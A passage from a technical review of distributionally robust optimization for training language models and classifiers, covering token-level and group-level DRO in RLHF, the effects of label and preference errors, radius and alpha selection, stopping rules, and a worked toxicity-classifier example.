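Small groups also make estimation harder. *TPO*'s bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs from that group. With their two balls, Xu and colleagues get the same fourth-root rate in the size of the whole dataset, compared with a square-root rate for ordinary DPO. Both analyses assume a simplified model, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether robust training can achieve a better rate.

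### Passages within an answer

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, move the adversary inside the answer. Despite the title, the units are passages of several tokens. The method builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a reinforcement learning method that gives every token its own reward, based on how much more likely a DPO-trained model is to produce it than the reference model. For each batch of 256 answers, the new method takes these steps:

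1. Cut each answer at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.05, with at least 16 tokens per passage and at most eight passages.
2. Average the token losses $\ell$ within each passage to get its loss $L$.
3. Give every answer equal starting weight and divide it equally among the answer's passages.
4. Compute the worst case over the passages and update the model.

For the KL ball, step 4 gives weights proportional to the starting weight times $e^{\eta L}$, with $\eta$ set so that the divergence equals the radius, 0.01. For the chi-squared ball with radius 0.1, the method minimises the average passage loss plus $\sqrt{0.1}$ times its standard deviation.

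These balls are small. The weight ratios have a standard deviation of at most 0.32 in a chi-squared ball of this radius and about 0.14 in the KL ball.

The loss also differs from the log loss because it is roughly the negative of the advantage, which measures how much better a token did than the model's average in that position. The adversary therefore gives more weight to passages that did worse than expected, such as the step that left out the price. No new mixture of prompts would make bad last steps more common while leaving the rest of each answer unchanged, so the DRO bound gives little information about future users. The method is better understood as a way to direct training towards mistakes.

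Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics prompts. GSM8K contains school problems similar to the training prompts, MATH-500 has harder competition problems, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2% | 66.0% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| Chi-squared, whole answers | 77.7% | – | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Chi-squared, passages | 78.7% | 66.8% | 22.4% | 27.3% |
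| KL, whole answers | 76.8% | – | 18.6% | 26.3% |
| KL, passages | 77.3% | 67.6% | 18.8% | 26.3% |

On GSM8K, most of the gain remains when each answer is treated as a single unit. Using passages as the units helps mainly the chi-squared version on MATH-500, where it adds 3.8 points, or 19 problems. The gain was largest on the benchmark closest to the training data and much smaller on its Spanish translation, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to distribution shift. DAPO, a recent reinforcement learning method without this adversary, reached 78.0% on GSM8K but took about three times as long to train.

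Each figure comes from a single training run. The robust versions also used half of RTO's initial KL penalty and twice as many answers per round, which may explain part of the difference.

On programming tasks with Qwen3-8B, the robust versions raised accuracy from 60.6% to 69.0% and 70.2% on MBPP, and from 37.8% to 40.0% and 40.5% on LiveCodeBench. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 69.4% on MBPP and 40.5% on LiveCodeBench, so the robust versions mostly recovered the accuracy that RTO had lost.

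### Prompts grouped by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies Group DRO to mathematics prompts, with groups that change during training. The method records how often at least one of eight answers to each prompt was correct in recent rounds, and sorts the prompts by this rate into bins of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. A prompt changes bins only when its rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so chance alone rarely moves it.

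The underlying training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a "group" is the set of answers to one prompt. The model writes four answers, each gets a reward $r_j$ of 1 or −1, and the advantage of an answer is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The adversary keeps a running average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin $b$ and multiplies the advantages in that bin by $\exp(\eta S_b)$, up to a cap. Group DRO uses the same exponential weighting, but with a sum instead of a running average.

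A second method keeps the weights unchanged and varies the number of answers the model generates for each prompt, keeping the average at four. The table shows the share of benchmark problems with at least one correct answer out of eight, measured at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
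| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains from reweighting are 5 to 7 percentage points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative gains of 9% to 13%. Reallocating answers did about as well, so worst-case weights are not the only way to get such gains. Most of the results are averages over problems, but in a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

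The loss that drives this adversary is a poor measure of failure. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so the advantages for each prompt add up to zero. As long as the model being updated is still the one that wrote the answers, a prompt's average loss is therefore zero whether one answer in four was right or three, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. This may be why the weights in one of the reported runs favoured the bins with success rates between 60% and 90% over the prompts that the model solved least often. Panaganti and colleagues describe these bins as the frontier where learning is most efficient. Favouring them is a sensible teaching strategy, but it is not the same as protecting the worst group.

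### Hard problems and wrong reference answers

At the end of training, about 45% of the prompts were still in the lowest bin for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. These prompts may be too hard for the model, or their reference answers may be wrong. Either way, a prompt on which every answer fails does no direct harm in GRPO. All four rewards are −1, so all four advantages are zero and stay zero when multiplied by a large weight.

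Wrong reference answers are dangerous when the model sometimes matches them. Suppose the model gives the same wrong number as the reference 5% of the time. About 19% of rounds with four answers will contain at least one match. When exactly one answer matches, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the error. The chance that at least one of eight answers matches is 34%, which puts the prompt in the 30–40% bin. A hard problem that has a correct reference answer and that the model solves 5% of the time produces the same rewards, so it falls in the same bin and gets the same weight.

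If errors are concentrated in the difficult bins, giving those bins extra weight raises the errors' share of the total weight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts have wrong reference answers, and all 50 are among the 200 prompts that the adversary counts three times. The share of the total weight on prompts with wrong answers rises from 5% to 11%.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell consistently as the share of incorrect annotations rose, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no level that was clearly safe. The model's reasoning also got shorter, from 1,343 tokens on clean data to 932 when every annotation was wrong. With half the annotations wrong, several improved algorithms still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained on clean data.

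Trimming high-loss examples is even less suitable here than it was for classifiers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that examples with a small loss are not necessarily beneficial in this kind of training. Advantages are zero both when the model always solves a prompt and when it never does, so a small loss doesn't show that the reference answer is right. Agreement among the failed answers is more informative. If seven of eight attempts give the same number and it differs from the reference, a person should check the reference. If those seven attempts all give different numbers, the problem is more likely to be hard.

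### Wrongly recorded preferences

Preference pairs raise the same question, but DPO has no equivalent of the zero advantage. If the model favours the better answer by a margin $m$, reversing the preference raises the pair's loss by $m$, so the KL ball multiplies its weight by $e^{m/\tau}$. Suppose 5 of 100 preferences are reversed by mistake and the margin is 2 in every pair. The five mistakes get 28% of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 74% at $\tau=0.5$. At the temperatures Xu and colleagues used in their benchmark experiments, between 0.005 and 0.1, they would get practically all of it. Their data contained few such mistakes because they paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt, as scored by a reward model, whereas human judgements include many pairs that are closer in quality.

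*TPO* tested training data in which some preference pairs had been deliberately reversed. When the reversals were random, rDPO did best; it corrects for random errors but requires their rate as an input. *TPO* generally did better than DPO. When an attacker reversed the pairs with the largest reward differences, *TPO* did best at high rates of reversal, possibly because it penalises large margins. In Chu and colleagues' earlier results, reversing a quarter of the initial preferences hurt one model and helped another, which suggests caution about small differences in such tests.

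These tests assume that each pair has a correct preference. With real annotators, a surprising recorded preference may be an accidental error or the sincere view of a minority, and the loss is the same in both cases. Asking the same annotator again would catch many of the errors. To learn whether a view is common in a group, the developer needs judgements from other members of that group, and so has to know who the annotators are.

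## Setting the radius, stopping training and checking the result

After choosing a kind of uncertainty set, a developer has to decide how large to make it, when to stop training, and whether the resulting model is better than one from ordinary training. All three steps are much harder without group labels.

### From the smallest group to alpha

Under the textbook rule, the developer sets CVaR's α to the share of the smallest group that needs protection, and so needs to know only that group's approximate size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest taking that size from a known group. In their data on doses of a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients, so α = 0.05 covers every group at least that large.

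This rule gave far too small an α in the DORO experiments. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the smallest group was blond men, with about 0.8% of the training images. Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy from both DORO variants at α = 0.25, about 30 times that share, and from plain CVaR at 0.1. The smallest group in CivilComments, toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam, makes up 0.4% of the training data, and the best α for CVaR was again 0.1. The larger values worked better even though they weaken the guarantee. At α = 0.25, the adversary can raise a group's share from 0.8% to only about 3%, so the guarantee no longer covers a test set made up of that group.

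### Effective sample size

One reason is that a small α leaves few examples to learn from. Suppose the losses contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A weighted average with weights $q_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i q_i^2$, while a plain average over $m$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The weighted average is therefore as noisy as a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

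examples, the effective sample size. CVaR gives a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ to each of $\alpha n$ examples and zero to the rest, so

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\alpha n\cdot\frac{1}{(\alpha n)^2}}=\alpha n.$$

For any reweighting at chi-squared divergence $D$ from equal weights, the same formula gives $n/(1+2D)$.

Zhai and colleagues used batches of 400 photographs. Each training step would use 100 of them at α = 0.25, but only about three at α = 0.008. With a batch of 128 comments and α = 0.004, each step would use about half a comment.

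Wrong labels are another reason. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise. If those images had the highest losses, they would get over 60% of the weight at α = 0.008 and 2% at α = 0.25. Training instability suggests that both reasons matter. At α = 0.1, average test accuracy under CVaR varied from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM. Discarding the 1% of each batch with the highest losses cut CVaR's standard deviation to 4.0 points, although the effective sample size hardly changed.

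*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) shows that training on only the hardest examples can give much lower accuracy than training on a random subset. On CivilComments, a model trained on a subset of the hardest examples had a worst-group accuracy of 7.2% and an average accuracy of 11.1%, compared with 66.6% and 77.3% for a model trained on a random subset.

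### Average loss against sensitivity

Many rules for setting the radius protect against sampling error but not against future change. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses calibration data to compute a radius for a transport-cost set, which shrinks to zero as the data grow. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that radii from general probability bounds can be conservative, and that resampling and validation rules adapt better to the data.

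Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem*, object to both approaches. A 95% confidence level has no particular connection to good performance on new data, and a radius chosen for the best average performance in validation is likely to be too small, because such a rule ignores robustness. They treat the radius as a trade between the average loss and its sensitivity, meaning how fast the worst-case loss rises as the set grows from nothing. For the chi-squared ball,

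$$\max_{D(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_q[\ell_\theta]=\mathbb E_p[\ell_\theta]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell_\theta)},$$

as long as the formula for the worst-case weights makes none of them negative. The sensitivity is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. The ten comments from the first CVaR example have an average loss of 0.7 and a variance of 0.87, so a radius of 0.02 gives a worst case of 0.89.

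To plot the trade, a developer can:

1. Train one model at each of several radii, including zero, with the same tuning.
2. Compute each model's average loss and the standard deviation of its losses on held-out data.
3. Plot one against the other and drop every model that another beats on both.
4. Choose among the rest by how much average loss the extra robustness is worth.

In an example about how much stock to order, Gotoh and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by 10%, from 211 to 190, but expected profit fell by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. They say that no choice of radius is correct in general.

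For text, the plot's vertical axis should not be the standard deviation, because it is sensitive to wrong labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, with 20 mislabelled and 50 from a rare group, the mislabelled comments account for 74% of the variance. A developer with some labelled examples of the feared shift should plot the loss on those instead.

Li and colleagues offer an alternative that uses attributes the developer can observe, such as length, source or a description of the text. They train a second model to predict the loss from these attributes, then compute CVaR over the predicted losses on separate data, with a correction for prediction errors. Random label errors largely average out in the predicted losses. They also look for α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.5 and the attributes show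 only whether an example is in the rare group. The predicted losses are then 1.5 for that group and 0.18 for all other examples, and α* is 21%. CVaR over the losses of individual examples would give 37%, because it treats the mislabelled examples as a subpopulation.

### Stopping and selection without group labels

Training produces many versions of a model, and researchers usually keep the one with the lowest average error on validation data. With the training settings fixed, Michel and colleagues compared this stopping rule with others for P-DRO on BiasedSST, the film reviews with the added phrase "so ,".

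| Stopping rule | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0% |
| Minmax | 25% |
| Minmax with a KL limit | 31% |
| Greedy-Minmax | 32% |
| True groups | 51% |

The Minmax rule reuses the adversaries from training. At each checkpoint, the developer saves the model and the weights that the current adversary gives to the validation examples. Every model then gets a score, which is its highest weighted loss under any of the saved adversaries, and the model with the lowest score wins. Suppose two models have these validation losses:

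| | Equal weights | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Model A has the lower average loss, but Minmax picks model B. The limit discards adversaries whose weights have a KL divergence of more than log 10 (about 2.3 nats) from the original distribution. Greedy-Minmax saves storage by keeping only the best model so far and comparing it with each new one.

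The three Minmax versions have standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, so the differences among them mean little. All three are far better than choosing the stopping point by average error and far worse than choosing it by true groups. Minmax cannot detect a failure on the rare group if no saved adversary gives that group much weight. The rules differed much less when used to choose training settings, with 31% for average error, 36% for Minmax with the KL limit and 38% for true groups.

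Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR on validation data does not reliably find the one that does best on the worst group. CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group loss. On CelebA, CVaR with DORO had a worst-group accuracy of 72.2% when Zhai and colleagues selected the model with group labels, 45.4% when they used average accuracy and 39.8% when they used CVaR. ERM selected by average accuracy reached 45.8%, so DORO's advantage depended on group labels in the validation data.

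The best simple rule since then is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest, which uses the class labels that every classification dataset has. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to CivilComments, and worst-group accuracy was 3.2 points lower than at the best possible stopping point, compared with 13.7 points lower when stopping by average accuracy. The rule suits toxicity data because most errors are on the rare toxic class. It would probably fail on BiasedSST, where a model that relies entirely on "so ," is still about 95% accurate on both classes.

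Other methods try to recover the groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses an ERM model's predictions to divide the validation data into artificial groups, then selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Such groups may be inaccurate, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that selection worked with true group labels but led to a poor model when the labels were inaccurate.

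Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids the stopping problem by using a fully trained model. He applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and collects the examples whose predictions change, since a model fits examples less securely when they break a shortcut. Rebalancing the training data with this list raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing with the true groups. The method would need a suitable perturbation for text.

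Long training can hurt the worst group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell as training went on, whereas methods such as Just Train Twice assume that early models do worst on rare groups. Published comparisons tend not to show how much model selection depends on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. A developer without these labels can expect lower accuracy.

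### Checks on a trained model

The following checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive, and a bad result early on can save the cost of the rest.

1. Read the 100 or so examples with the largest weights. If they are garbled, or most come from one source or annotator, the adversary has found something other than the feared shift. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) did this for the MultiNLI examples that Just Train Twice repeats. It found 14 annotation errors, 10 of them among examples that an outlier detector had flagged.
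2. Draw another 100 examples with probability proportional to their weights, and have people label them without seeing the recorded labels. The share of wrong labels in this sample estimates their share of the total weight. If 40 are wrong, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%, and the model is learning mostly from errors in its worst cases. The set is then too large or the adversary too free.
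3. Compute the effective sample size, both for the whole dataset and for a typical batch. A low value means that training depends on a handful of examples, which the model may memorise. For the 1,000 comments, the exponential weights at temperature 1 give 89. This number says nothing about whether those examples are the right ones, so it cannot replace reading them.
4. Compare the model with ERM and with equal sampling of groups, or of classes if there are no groups, and try equally many settings for each. This shows whether the gain came from tuning or from simple rebalancing. Yang and colleagues gave each method 16 random settings and no group labels. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 63.2% for ERM, 62.9% for CVaR and 61.0% for equal sampling of classes. On MultiNLI, the figures were 66.4%, 48.2% and 66.8%.
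5. Test on a shift that played no part in the design, such as comments from another platform or a later year. A model that improves only on the shift used for tuning has adapted to that test. The developer should measure precision here as well as accuracy, because Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision on their worst class. For a toxicity filter, low precision on the toxic class means more false alarms.

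### A toxicity classifier with 3% label errors

Suppose a company has 100,000 comments labelled toxic or not, with 3% of the labels wrong and no record of who wrote the comments. It plans to open its service in a new region. Its staff estimate from a random sample that 5% of the comments are in that region's dialect, and they expect the share to reach 30%. They assume that the way people write and the labelling rules will stay the same.

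The feared shift gives each dialect comment a weight of 30/5 = 6 and every other comment a weight of 70/95 = 0.74. CVaR at α = 1/6 therefore covers it, and α = 0.05 would be needed only for a test set entirely in the dialect. The difference matters because wrong labels could take 60% of the weight at α = 0.05 but at most 18% at α = 1/6. The KL divergence of the shift is

$$0.3\log 6+0.7\log 0.74\approx0.32\text{ nats},$$

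and its effective sample size is 43,000 comments.

RP-DRO is a reasonable first choice for the kind of uncertainty set, given its results on dialects and random label errors. The staff should adjust its temperature until the weights are about 0.32 nats from equal weights. If the effective sample size is then far below 43,000, the adversary is concentrating weight on fewer comments than the feared shift would.

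Before training, they should clean the labels. They can have people relabel the 5,000 comments with the highest loss under a model that was not trained on them. If this corrects 1,800 of the 3,000 errors, the error rate falls to 1.2%.

They also need a small sample of dialect comments with reliable labels. Finding 400 means reading about 8,000 random comments. A dialect classifier would reduce the reading but would miss some kinds of dialect comment. They can use half of the sample to decide when to stop training and to choose the temperature, and keep the other half for the final test. With 200 test comments and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the test can confirm only a large gain.

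The company should then run the five checks, comparing RP-DRO with ERM on the cleaned labels and with ERM that samples toxic and non-toxic comments equally. It should keep the ERM model if RP-DRO's gain on the dialect is within the margin of error, or if a large share of the heavily weighted comments are still mislabeled. If it cannot afford the dialect sample, it should also use ERM, with worst-class accuracy deciding when to stop training, because it could not tell whether DRO had helped.

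ERM with better data is also the better choice when the new region's users will write in ways that the 5,000 existing dialect comments do not represent. Even if those comments are representative, collecting more reduces the need for DRO. Adding 5,000 correctly labelled dialect comments would raise the dialect's share of the training data to 9.5% and halve the required radius to 0.16 nats. Adding about 36,000 instead would raise the share to 30% and reduce the required radius to zero.
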